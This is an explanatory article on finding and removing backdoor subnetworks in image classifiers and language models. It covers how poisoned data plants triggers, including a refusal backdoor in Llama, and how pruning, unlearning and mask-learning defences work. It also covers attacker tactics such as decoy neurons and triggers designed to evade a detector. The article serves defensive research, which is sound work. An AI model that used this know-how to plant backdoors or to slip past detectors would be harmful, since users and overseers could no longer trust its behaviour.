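# Extracting a sparse backdoor subnetwork from a trained network and comparing its size and compute with the full model

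## What a backdoor subnetwork is

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the network behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. A trained network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and the backdoor often depends on a small share of them. A backdoor subnetwork is a part of the network that still produces the attacker's output with the rest of the network removed. Researchers extract these subnetworks to study backdoors and remove them. A small subnetwork may need less memory and arithmetic than the whole network.

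### A sticker and a phrase

The standard image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a traffic-sign detector and a US dataset of 8,612 images. Gu and colleagues superimposed a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on copies of the stop signs, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the detector on the original and altered images together. This is data poisoning, which changes the network's weights through training rather than by hand. Because training reduces the error on whatever examples are supplied, the altered copies push the network to treat the square as evidence of a speed limit.

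The finished network classified 90.3% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unaltered images it averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so a buyer testing it on ordinary photographs would hardly notice the difference. Gu and colleagues also tested the attack outside the dataset by sticking a yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

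The 90.3% is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. The 89.3% is the clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger. To measure ASR, an evaluator adds the trigger to test images not used in training and counts how many the network assigns to the target class. Including images that already belong to that class inflates the ASR. For example, if the test set has ten equally common classes and all are included, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10%.

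Language models can be backdoored in the same way. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model with eight billion parameters, on 1,000 instruction-answer pairs. In 10% of them, the prompt opened with the nonsense phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" and the answer was a fixed refusal. After eight passes over this data, the model refused every test prompt that opened with the phrase (an ASR of 100%), including questions from a dataset not used in fine-tuning.

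Clean accuracy cannot be measured directly on free text, which has no single correct label, so Yu and colleagues compared the model's wording with reference answers and ran standard benchmarks. The score on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed at 72.5%, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69.7% to 68.8%.

### Masks, units and kept fraction

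Write the trained network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the list of parameters. A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, and the masked network is

f(x; m⊙θ),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If θ = (0.8, −1.2, 0.3, 2.0) and m = (1, 0, 0, 1), the masked network runs with (0.8, 0, 0, 2.0). Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this notation in their search for small subnetworks that train as well as the full network, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, carried it over to backdoored image classifiers. Extracting a backdoor subnetwork then means finding a mask with few ones that keeps the ASR high, usually by an optimisation that charges for every one in the mask.

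A mask entry can control more than one weight. The unit it switches on or off may be a single weight, a neuron, a channel (one of the feature maps that a layer of an image network produces) or an attention head (one of the parallel components that a language model uses to relate words to each other). Coarser units make the mask much shorter. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) count 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights in ResNet-18, a common image classifier.

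Papers also differ slightly in what they mean by "removing" a neuron. Wu and Wang set its incoming weights to zero but keep its bias, the constant added to its input, so a removed neuron can still output a fixed value. Yu and colleagues multiply the neuron's output by its mask entry, so a removed neuron outputs zero.

The kept fraction is the number of ones in the mask divided by its length, which is 50% in the example with four weights. Most papers instead report "sparsity", which can mean either the share kept or the share removed. Frankle and Carbin use it for the share kept, so a mask that leaves 25% of the weights has a sparsity of 25%. *Quarantine* uses it for the share removed, so a network with a sparsity ratio of 99.97% keeps 0.03% of its weights. Yu and colleagues use both meanings in one paper, where a circuit of "0.42% sparsity" contains 0.42% of the units and a circuit of 98.3%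 sparsity contains 1.7%.

### Carrying out the attack and stopping it

Yu and colleagues give those two circuits the same name, but they also differ in kind. The 1.7% circuit is a sufficient subnetwork, meaning that it still carries out the attack when run alone. The 0.42% circuit is a removal set, meaning that deleting it from the full network stops the attack. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of the parts of language models that predict each word from the one before, calls the general forms of these properties sufficiency and necessity. It also notes that the full network trivially has both, so the interesting question is how small each set can be. The two minimum sizes can differ.

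For example, suppose a network has two parallel paths of three neurons each, A1→A2→A3 and B1→B2→B3, and the trigger sends a signal of 1 down each. Each neuron passes on what it receives, and the output adds the two results. The attack fires when the sum is at least 1, so either path is enough on its own.

| Neurons left in the network | Sum at the output | Does the attack fire? |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 2 | Yes |
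| A1, A2, A3 | 1 | Yes |
| B1, B2, B3 (path A deleted) | 1 | Yes |
| A2, A3, B2, B3 (A1 and B1 deleted) | 0 | No |
| A1, B1 | 0 | No |

Path A is a sufficient subnetwork of three neurons, but deleting it does not stop the attack because path B still works. Deleting just A1 and B1 does stop the attack, although those two neurons cannot carry it out alone. If each path had only one neuron, the sufficient subnetwork would instead be the smaller set, since one neuron could carry out the attack but a defender would have to delete two to stop it.

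*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such structures as logic gates. The neurons along one path form an AND, because all of them are needed to carry the signal, and the two paths meet in an OR. The smallest set that reproduces a behaviour contains every input to each AND gate and any one input to each OR gate, whereas the smallest set whose deletion destroys the behaviour contains any one input to each AND gate and every input to each OR gate. A search that rewards faithful behaviour and small size will drop the spare path, because keeping it adds units without making the behaviour more faithful. In the paper's experiments on ordinary language tasks, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, so the problem also occurs outside toy networks.

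*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that the smallest removal set is a minimum hitting set, the smallest collection of units that includes at least one member of every sufficient subnetwork. In the example, {A1, B1} includes one neuron from each path. The theorem assumes that adding units to a sufficient subnetwork always leaves it sufficient. Real networks can violate this, since some neurons suppress others. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently, and in practice researchers accept a small set that may not be the smallest.

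Yu and colleagues test both properties by running the extracted circuit alone and running the network without the deleted units. Their sufficient subnetwork for the refusal backdoor is about four times the size of the removal set. One likely reason is that a subnetwork running alone needs an unbroken route from input to output, including general-purpose units that the rest of the model also uses, while a removal set only has to break that route. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) accounts for shared units in image classifiers. The method learns one mask that removes the backdoor and an inverse mask that preserves it, and both masks keep a shared backbone of channels. Without the backbone, the masks would have to split the network into two working parts, each with channels in every layer.

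The two sets differ even more in membership than in size. On Llama, the units shared by the sufficient subnetwork and the cleaned network (the full network minus the removal set) make up 1.70% of the total, which is the whole sufficient subnetwork to within rounding. Nearly all the units that carry out the attack on their own therefore remain in a network that no longer responds to the trigger, and most of the deleted units are outside the sufficient subnetwork. The shared units could not exceed 1.7% of the total, the size of the subnetwork itself, though Yu and colleagues read the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities.

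Some methods use one set of units both to reproduce the backdoor and to remove it. In *Harmless Backdoor-based Client-side Watermarking in Federated Learning*, Luo and Chow (2024) study models that many parties train jointly. They rank the units in each layer by their link to the backdoor, copy the top 20% into a small standalone network to search for the trigger, and set the same units to zero in the original. A set that large may well include the backdoor's redundant paths too. With a smaller set, it is less safe to assume that units which can produce the backdoor on their own are also units whose removal disables it, or the reverse.

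### Why researchers expected it to be small

Gu and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the simplest way to build a backdoor would be to add a second network alongside the first to detect the trigger, and a final layer that changes the normal output when the trigger is present. An attacker who must deliver the architecture that the customer ordered cannot do this, so training has to fit the trigger detector into the existing weights. The detector should need few of them, because recognising one fixed sticker is far easier than telling road signs apart. In a version of their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the sticker was present.

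Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a defence. They ran clean inputs through a backdoored network, recorded the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deleted neurons starting with the quietest. They stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. Neurons that respond to the trigger and stay quiet otherwise should disappear early in this process, at little cost to normal performance. The results for three systems were:

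| System | Trigger | ASR before pruning | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A particular pair of sunglasses | 99% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | A noise pattern | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | A Post-it note | 98% | 35% |

The traffic-sign figures use a different formula because that attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a target class. ASR for these figures is one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy, so every misclassification counts as a success and a low score is harder to reach.

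These figures support the idea that a backdoor occupies its own neurons, but they are weaker evidence that it occupies only a few. The ASR collapsed only after Liu and colleagues deleted between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer, and many of the deleted neurons responded to neither kind of input. The defence also never runs the deleted neurons alone, so it identifies a set of neurons whose removal disables the backdoor, but not how large a subnetwork is needed to produce the backdoor behaviour.

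Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can undo the separation. Their "pruning-aware" attacker trains a clean network, deletes its quiet neurons, trains the rest on poisoned data, and then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys. Clean and triggered inputs now activate the same neurons, and the defender's pruning removes the decoys first. On the face-recognition network, pruning didn't lower the ASR until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. The full method, fine-pruning, adds a round of retraining on clean data. It reduced the ASR of this attack to 0% on faces and speech but only to 37% on traffic signs. Later attacks resisted fine-pruning more strongly. When Wu and Wang tested it in 2021 with 500 clean images, it cut the ASR of a sticker-style attack from almost 100% to 5%, but an attack that blends its trigger into the image still succeeded 65% of the time.

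An extracted subnetwork has three main uses. It can help find the trigger, because an optimiser can use a small network with little other function to search for the input pattern that sets off the attack, as Luo and Chow do. It can flag triggered inputs as they arrive if it responds to the trigger and little else. For example, the refusal circuit of Yu and colleagues fired on every triggered prompt and almost no clean ones. The subnetwork can also help a defender repair the model by identifying which units to delete or retrain.

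## Choosing the units and finding a signal for the backdoor

Before searching for a mask, a researcher has to choose the unit that each mask entry controls and a signal that distinguishes the backdoor from the network's normal behaviour. The unit determines the length of the mask and how precisely it can select parts of the network. The choice of signal depends on what the researcher has, which may include the trigger, a few clean samples or the training set, or may be only the weights.

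### Single weights, channels, heads and layers

The number of mask entries varies enormously with the unit. These are the approximate counts for ResNet-18 and for the Llama model in which Yu and colleagues planted their refusal backdoor:

| Unit | ResNet-18 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single weight | 11 million | 8 billion |
| Neuron or channel | 4,810 | 458,752 (feed-forward neurons) |
| Attention head | none | 1,024 |
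| Layer | 18 | 32 |

In image networks, "neuron" usually means a channel. Liu and colleagues, for example, use "pruning a neuron" to mean removing one of a layer's output channels, and the neuron counts below follow that usage. In the last convolutional layers of ResNet-18, each channel's mask entry controls 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 weights.

Learning a mask with Adam, a standard optimiser, requires storing four numbers per entry: the mask value, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes each, a mask over eight billion weights needs 128 GB on top of the model, while a mask over 1,024 attention heads needs 16 KB. A mask with more entries is also easier to overfit when the defender has only a few hundred samples.

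Removing finer units does less damage to the rest of the network. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of disabling the neurons most closely linked to a backdoor: setting all their weights to zero, or pooling their weights and zeroing only the most suspicious 70%. With each method, they included more neurons until the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.05% or lower. For a sticker-style backdoor on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, clean accuracy was 69.5% after deleting whole neurons and 80.9% after deleting selected weights. For three other attacks, deleting selected weights gave clean accuracy between 6 and 9 percentage points higher than deleting whole neurons.

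Zeroing 70% of the weights in each neuron separately gave no consistent gain. Lin and colleagues suspect this leaves part of the strongest backdoor neurons in place, so the search has to delete more neurons to compensate. Their results support choosing neurons first, then weights from the whole selected group. This also avoids using a mask over every weight in the network.

Heads and layers are much coarser units. One attention head in this Llama model has about a million weights of its own. A mask over layers can show roughly where a backdoor is, but it can rarely isolate the backdoor because normal inputs pass through the same layers. Removing whole heads or channels, however, leaves smaller matrices that ordinary hardware can process faster.

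### When the trigger is known

A researcher who planted the backdoor, or a defender who has caught an attack in progress, has the trigger and can measure the backdoor directly. A simple measure is trigger-activated change, the difference in a neuron's activation on the same images with and without the trigger. If a channel averages 0.1 on clean images and 1.6 on the same images with a trigger sticker added, its change is 1.5. Lin and colleagues use this measure as the ground truth for judging other signals.

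A large change in a neuron's activation when the trigger is added shows that the neuron responds to the trigger, but that response may have little effect on later layers. The loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's chosen output, is a better guide because it depends on the network's final output. We can search for a small mask that keeps this loss low, which gives a sufficient subnetwork, or for a few deletions that make it high, which gives a removal set.

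Poison unlearning applies the same loss to the weights themselves. It adjusts them to raise the loss on triggered inputs until the attack stops working, and the weights that change most are candidates for the backdoor.

### Clean unlearning

Most defenders have never seen the trigger, but they often have some inputs they trust, such as a test set or photographs they took themselves. The 2018 pruning defence of Liu and colleagues deleted neurons that stay quiet on such inputs, but an attacker could defeat it with decoys. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, instead use clean samples to destroy the network's normal behaviour and look at what survives. The procedure, called clean unlearning, has four steps:

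1. Copy the network and run a batch of clean images through the copy.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct labels a low probability.
3. Change every weight slightly in the direction that raises the loss, the reverse of ordinary training.
4. Repeat until accuracy on the clean images falls to chance, which is 10% with ten classes.

Li and colleagues needed 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and between 5 and 15 passes over them. In their tests, going from 10 passes to 15 did not lower the repaired network's ASR any further, but it substantially reduced clean accuracy for four of five attacks.

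The way gradients are computed partly explains why the backdoor survives clean unlearning. The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by an error signal from the neuron it feeds. If a trigger detector outputs zero on every clean image, the weights leading out of it have zero gradient. In a network whose neurons output zero below a threshold, the weights leading into the detector also have zero gradient. Clean unlearning would therefore leave such a detector unchanged.

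Real backdoor neurons are not perfectly silent, and Lin and colleagues found that clean unlearning changes them a great deal. They measured the change in neuron k by adding up the absolute changes in its weights:

NWC(k) = Σᵢ |θ̂ₖᵢ − θₖᵢ|,

where θₖᵢ is the neuron's i-th weight before unlearning and θ̂ₖᵢ is the same weight afterwards. If the weights go from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.2, −0.1), the neuron weight change is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. Lin and colleagues then ran clean unlearning and poison unlearning separately on networks with four different backdoors. In the last convolutional layer, the neurons that changed most in one process also tended to change most in the other. A defender can therefore use clean samples to estimate which neurons poison unlearning would have picked out, without having the trigger.

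Poison unlearning lowers these neurons' response to triggered inputs, whereas clean unlearning raises it. Lin and colleagues infer that the stronger backdoor activations outweigh the features the network needs for normal classification, so amplifying the backdoor is an easy way to make the network misclassify clean images. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that the unlearned network tends to assign the attacker's target class to every clean image, which also lets the defender identify that class.

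The two groups disagree about which neurons to suspect. Li and colleagues reasoned that backdoor neurons should change least in clean unlearning, since only the clean neurons unlearn anything. Lin and colleagues have stronger evidence that backdoor neurons change most, because they measured the weight changes directly. They also compared their ranking of neurons with a ranking by trigger-activated change, and it matched better than the rankings from four other methods, including Fine-Pruning and Li and colleagues' own. A defender who ranks neurons by weight change should therefore start with those that changed most.

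### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li and colleagues turn the unlearned network into a pruning mask by repairing it in a restricted way. They freeze the unlearned weights θ̂ and give each channel a multiplier between 0 and 1, starting at 1. They then train only the multipliers, on the same clean images, to bring the loss back down:

minimise over m ∈ [0,1]ⁿ the average of L(f(x; m⊙θ̂), y),

where n is the number of channels, y is the correct label of image x and L is the cross-entropy loss. After 20 passes, they delete the channels whose multipliers are below a threshold. They make these deletions in the original network, so the damage from unlearning does not carry over.

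The amplification that Lin and colleagues observed explains the low multipliers. Every multiplier starts at its maximum, so the search can improve clean accuracy only by turning channels down, and the obvious candidates are backdoor channels that now interfere with clean images. Li and colleagues instead say that the repair reuses dormant backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. This explains the low multipliers less directly, because a channel that had taken over a useful clean function would need a high multiplier.

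Both stages are necessary. Against the sticker attack on CIFAR-10, learning the mask without first unlearning left the ASR at 100%. Pruning straight after unlearning reduced the ASR to 0%, but clean accuracy fell to 40.5%. Using a coarse unit also matters, because a repair that can adjust every weight can reverse the unlearning and restore the original network, including the backdoor.

With both stages, the method deleted 41 of about 4,800 channels in ResNet-18. This cut the ASR from 100% to 0.2% and clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.2%. The drop in ASR was abrupt, since deleting 23 channels had left it at 81%. Across 12 attacks, the method deleted between 28 and 155 channels and cut the average ASR from 96.3% to 5.0%.

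The defender may not need to mask the whole network. When Li and colleagues masked only the last of ResNet-18's four blocks, the ASR fell to 6.5% with no loss of clean accuracy. Masking only the first block lowered the ASR to 10.0%, but clean accuracy dropped to 73.4%. A mask that covers only part of the network therefore works better in the deeper layers, at least for this attack.

The method is less dependable when the backdoor is harder to separate from normal function. With 250 poisoned training images instead of 5,000, it removed the backdoor but left clean accuracy at 56.3%. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact network with fewer spare neurons, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 65.6%. More clean data did not always help, and for two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, raising the number of clean samples from 500 to 5,000 cut clean accuracy from nearly 90% to below 30%.

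Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In 2024, Lin and colleagues ran the method against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, and the average ASR afterwards was 29.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the method eliminated almost every backdoor but cut average clean accuracy from 56.2% to 32.2%. The 2023 figures therefore do not reliably predict how it will perform on an unfamiliar network.

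The 41 deleted channels are a removal set, and Li and colleagues did not test whether they could carry out the attack alone. Other work on clean samples has tried to recover both sides of the split. In 2025, Dunnett and colleagues used an inverse mask to synthesise perturbations that act like the unknown trigger.

### The backdoor expert

*BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of clean unlearning to detect triggered inputs while the network is in use. It copies the backdoored network and trains the copy on clean images with wrong labels. Each label moves to the next class, so with ten classes an image of class 3 is labeled 4 and an image of class 9 is labeled 0. On CIFAR-10, this training took one pass over 2,000 clean images.

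Xie and colleagues call the result a backdoor expert, because it loses much of its normal ability and keeps the backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.0001, clean accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points across their 12 attacks, while the ASR barely moved. At 0.001, both fell to nearly zero. The backdoor therefore disappears more slowly than the normal task, and a defender has to stop after the normal task has degraded but before the backdoor has. They suggest starting with a very small learning rate and raising it until clean accuracy drops substantially but stays above chance.

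To check an input, the defender runs it through both the original network and the expert. If the input contains the trigger, both should output the attacker's target class. If the input is clean, the original should output the correct class and the expert should usually output a different one, so matching outputs suggest that the input contains the trigger.

The expert still classifies some clean images correctly, so Xie and colleagues compare probabilities instead of relying on an exact match. They also add a third network, which they make by fine-tuning the original on correctly labelled clean images at a high learning rate. This weakens the backdoor and keeps most of the normal ability. If the original network assigns class c to an input x, the basic score is

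score(x) = P_fine-tuned(c | x) / P_expert(c | x),

and the defender rejects inputs with low scores. Suppose the original labels a triggered photograph "dog". If the fine-tuned network gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 and the expert gives it 0.95, the score is about 0.05. For a clean photograph of a cat, probabilities of 0.85 and 0.10 would give a score of 8.5. If both networks' probabilities were accurate for their own kind of input, this ratio would be the best possible test, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They are not fully accurate, so the working version adjusts the formula slightly.

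Xie and colleagues report detection as AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 50%. For the ASR and accuracy figures on CIFAR-10, they set the threshold to reject 1% of clean inputs, and they count a rejected attack as a failed attack. The averages were:

| Dataset | Backdoored networks | AUROC | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
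|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 attacks | 99.0% | 97.2% → 5.1% | 93.2% → 92.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 7 attacks | 100.0% | 98.2% → 2.0% | 96.6% → 96.5% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 networks | 100.0% | 97.0% → 1.0% | 75.2% → 75.1% |

The best of the four other detectors tested on CIFAR-10 averaged 83.5%. The expert alone achieves much of the combined performance. For a trigger blended across the whole image, the expert alone reached 96.8%, the fine-tuned network alone 96.4%, and the two together 99.2%. The combined figure was 91.2% with only 200 clean images and 72.9% with 100.

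An attacker who knows about the defence can evade it much more effectively. Xie and colleagues built their own expert from the backdoored network and searched for a new trigger that worked on the original but not on the expert. Average AUROC fell to 87.0% for the sticker-style backdoor and 57.6% for the blended one, which is close to guessing. However, this attack makes the trigger more visible or lowers the ASR.

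The expert can also respond to patterns that nobody planted, because networks trained on clean data sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that work like triggers. In one such network, the expert kept an ASR of 95.3% for the shortcut while its clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 44.8%. Surviving unlearning is therefore evidence of a backdoor-like function, but it does not show that an attacker planted it.

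A backdoor expert is a full-size network rather than a subnetwork, because training changes weights throughout the copy and removes none of them. Xie and colleagues did not test whether a smaller expert would work. The defence therefore runs three full networks on each input, which matters on limited hardware. For someone extracting a subnetwork, the expert may be more useful as a source of data, since the inputs it flags can supply the triggered examples needed for a mask search.

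These experiments all used image classifiers. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) extended clean unlearning to text classifiers, using it to expose a backdoor before other detection and removal methods run. Clean unlearning is harder to apply to chat models because free text has no chance-level accuracy at which to stop. Yu and colleagues, who extracted circuits from Llama in 2026, had the trigger because they had planted the backdoor themselves.

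### With the training set, or with no data

A developer who trained on data from untrusted sources may still have the poisoned examples somewhere in the training set. Finding them gives the developer real triggered inputs, so there is no need to guess what the trigger looks like. Anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, treats the examples that the network learns first as suspect because, as Lin and colleagues describe it, the loss falls faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones early in training.

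Confusion training, from 2023, uses wrong labels much as the backdoor expert does. Xie and colleagues explain that it trains a network on the suspect dataset and a small set of mislabelled clean samples. The wrong labels counteract what the network learns from ordinary examples but leave the link between the trigger and the target class intact. If the resulting network still predicts an example's given label, that example is probably poisoned. Unlike the backdoor expert, this method needs both the suspect training set and some samples the defender trusts.

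A defender with no data can only look for a signal in the weights. Channel Lipschitz pruning, from 2022, estimates how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input and deletes the most sensitive channels, on the theory that a small trigger needs strong amplification. When Lin and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the ASR of one from 98.3% to 2.2% but left the other seven above 68%. In 2024 they listed defence without clean data as an open problem and suggested generating substitute samples. If a defender can collect even a few hundred trustworthy inputs, it is better to do that first.

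| What you have | Which signal to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Loss on triggered inputs, with trigger-activated change as a quick first measure | Covers only the trigger you know about |
| A few hundred clean samples | Weight changes under clean unlearning, or a recovery mask | Less reliable when the attacker poisoned few examples |
| About 2,000 clean samples and a stream of live inputs | Matches between the network and a backdoor expert | An attacker can design a trigger to avoid the expert |
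| The possibly poisoned training set | Examples that the network learns unusually early, or still fits during confusion training | Some suspects may be clean |
| Only the weights | Channel sensitivity | Missed most attacks in Lin and colleagues' tests |

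## Learning the mask under a sparsity penalty

Researchers cannot try every mask, since even the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B allow 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations. They usually define a loss that is low for a small, working backdoor circuit, then adjust all the mask entries together by gradient descent while keeping the network's weights fixed.

### The objective

For a researcher who has the trigger, the objective has three parts:

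minimise over m: L_trigger(m) + L_clean(m) + λ Σᵤ mᵤ.

L_trigger is low when the masked network produces the attacker's output on triggered inputs. L_clean is low when the masked network's outputs differ from the full network's on ordinary inputs, which discourages masks that preserve the backdoor by keeping most of the network. The last term, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For a mask of zeros and ones, this sum is the number of units kept, so each kept unit adds λ to the loss.

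For example, suppose a network has three units, A, B and C, and the first two terms of the loss add up to 0.10 when all three are present. Removing A adds 2.00 to this sum, removing B adds 0.30 and removing C adds 0.02.

| Units kept | Loss before penalty | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 7.60 |
| A, B | 0.12 | **0.32** | 1.12 | 5.12 |
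| A | 0.42 | 0.52 | **0.92** | 2.92 |
| None | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 | **2.42** |

The four masks not shown never have the lowest total. The best mask keeps a unit when removing it would raise the loss by more than λ, so it keeps B at λ = 0.1 but not at 0.5. At λ = 2.5, removing even A would raise the loss by less than the penalty for keeping it, so the best mask is empty.

In a real network, the effect of removing a unit depends on which other units are present, so the sparsity penalty removes a backdoor's redundant paths.

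Values of λ from different papers are hard to compare because some methods sum the mask entries and others average them. When the mask is averaged over 4,800 channels, a λ of 10 gives a penalty of only about 0.002 per channel.

### Why a 0/1 mask blocks the gradient

Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. If a threshold converts that parameter to a mask value of 0 or 1, a slight change almost never alters the mask, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) describes the same problem in networks whose neurons are either on or off.

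One solution is to allow fractional mask entries during training and round them at the end. But ten units at 0.1 incur the same sparsity penalty as one unit at full strength, and a weak signal may still be enough to produce the attacker's output. Rounding then deletes all ten units, leaving a network that was never tested during optimisation.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses smooth gates to find circuits in language models, and replaces the sum of the mask entries with a smooth estimate of the number of open gates. It multiplies this size term by λ and the other losses by 1 − λ, so its λ is the size term's share of the total weight, between 0 and 1, rather than a penalty per unit.

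### The straight-through estimator

Yu and colleagues keep the 0/1 mask and replace its gradient with an approximation called the straight-through estimator. Each unit has a trainable number z, which gives two versions of its mask entry:

m = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

m̂ = 1 if m > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The forward pass uses m̂, so every unit is fully on or fully off. The backward pass treats the derivative of m̂ with respect to m as 1, as though the threshold were absent. One expression does both jobs:

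m_ste = m + sg(m̂ − m).

The stop-gradient function sg returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The expression therefore equals m + m̂ − m = m̂ but has the derivative of m.

The slope of the sigmoid is m(1 − m). Writing g for the derivative of the first two loss terms with respect to m̂, the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole objective:

gradient for z = (g + λ) × m(1 − m).

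For a useful unit, g is negative because turning the unit up lowers the loss. Gradient descent raises z when −g is larger than λ and lowers it when −g is smaller. This is the same rule as in the three-unit example, except that −g is a linear estimate of how much the loss would rise without the unit. If unit B has g = −0.3 and λ is 0.1, the bracket is −0.2 and z rises. If λ is 0.5, the bracket is +0.2 and z falls until the unit switches off.

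A unit whose mask value is zero can still have a gradient, which measures the effect of raising that value slightly. The search can therefore restore a unit it removed too early, unlike a method that deletes units one at a time.

The estimate is biased, however. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, notes that the gradient has the right sign for a single layer of on/off units but may have the wrong sign after passing through several. It reports better results without the factor m(1 − m), but Yu and colleagues keep this factor, as does *Switchable Activation Networks* (2026), a method for training networks that switch units on and off.

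Because of this factor, the starting value of z strongly affects how long a unit takes to reach the threshold. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0.2 and about 0.0066 at z = 5. If g + λ stays at 1 and plain gradient descent uses a learning rate of 0.01, a unit that starts at 0.2 reaches the threshold in about 80 steps, while one that starts at 5 takes about 15,800. Optimisers such as Adam reduce the gap by rescaling small gradients, but the unit that starts at 5 still has 25 times as far to travel.

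The main text of the SafeSeek paper says that z starts near infinity so that the mask initially leaves the model unchanged, but the slope there would be zero and nothing could be learned. The appendix gives a starting value of 0.2, which makes more sense. At 0.2, m is 0.55, which is above the threshold, so every unit is on and the model still starts unchanged.

The same slowdown can occur later if z drifts far from the threshold. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) limits this by clamping each trainable number between −1 and 1. Its loss combines the error on a task with the number of units kept. At every level of loss tested, the learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking units by their estimated effect.

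### SafeSeek's two masks

Yu and colleagues learn two masks on the same model at once. One defines the clean network that remains after deleting the removal set, and the other defines the sufficient subnetwork, which they call the backdoor circuit.

Write x for an ordinary prompt, x* for the same prompt with the trigger, y for the attacker's output, and ℓ for a measure of the difference between two outputs. The clean subgraph loss, averaged over the training prompts, is

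ℓ(clean(x), full(x)) + ℓ(clean(x*), full(x)).

The first term keeps the clean network close to the full model on ordinary prompts. The second trains it to answer a triggered prompt as the full model answers the same prompt without the trigger. This is stricter than only stopping the attack, because a network that produced gibberish would also avoid the attacker's output.

The backdoor circuit loss is

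−ℓ(circuit(x), full(x)) + ℓ(circuit(x*), y).

The second term trains the circuit to produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present. The first term has a minus sign, so it rewards the circuit for differing from the full model on ordinary prompts. If ℓ is a cross-entropy or a similar divergence, this term has no lower limit, and the optimiser can keep reducing the total loss by pushing the circuit's answers to ordinary prompts further from the full model's. Capping the term would prevent it from dominating the others.

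The third part covers size and overlap. If c and b are a unit's entries in the clean mask and the circuit mask, the penalty for that unit with the published weights is

c·b + 0.5(1 − c) + 5b.

| In the clean network? | In the backdoor circuit? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 5.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 |

The penalty is lowest when a unit is in the clean network and out of the circuit. Adding a unit to the circuit increases the penalty at least ten times as much as removing one from the clean network, so the circuit should contain only units that greatly improve the attack.

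The printed formula sums these penalties over all units. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, a penalty of 5 per neuron would far outweigh the other losses and leave the circuit empty, so the working version probably averages them. This is worth checking before reusing the published weights.

The overlap penalty is weak. Once a unit is in the circuit, dropping it from the clean network reduces the penalty only from 6 to 5.5. This may help explain why nearly all of the refusal circuit's units also remained in the clean network. The clean network may also have needed them.

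Yu and colleagues trained the masks for 100 passes over 100 prompts from the dataset used to plant the backdoor, with a learning rate of 0.01. A run takes about 30 minutes on a single A100 data-centre GPU. The search requires the trigger and the attacker's output. They also applied it to one backdoor triggered by the letters "cf" and another triggered by poetic style, so the trigger need not be a fixed phrase as long as the researcher can generate examples of it.

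### What happened without the estimator

To test the straight-through estimator, Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the refusal backdoor without it. These are the results for the clean network, which should resist the trigger and keep its normal abilities:

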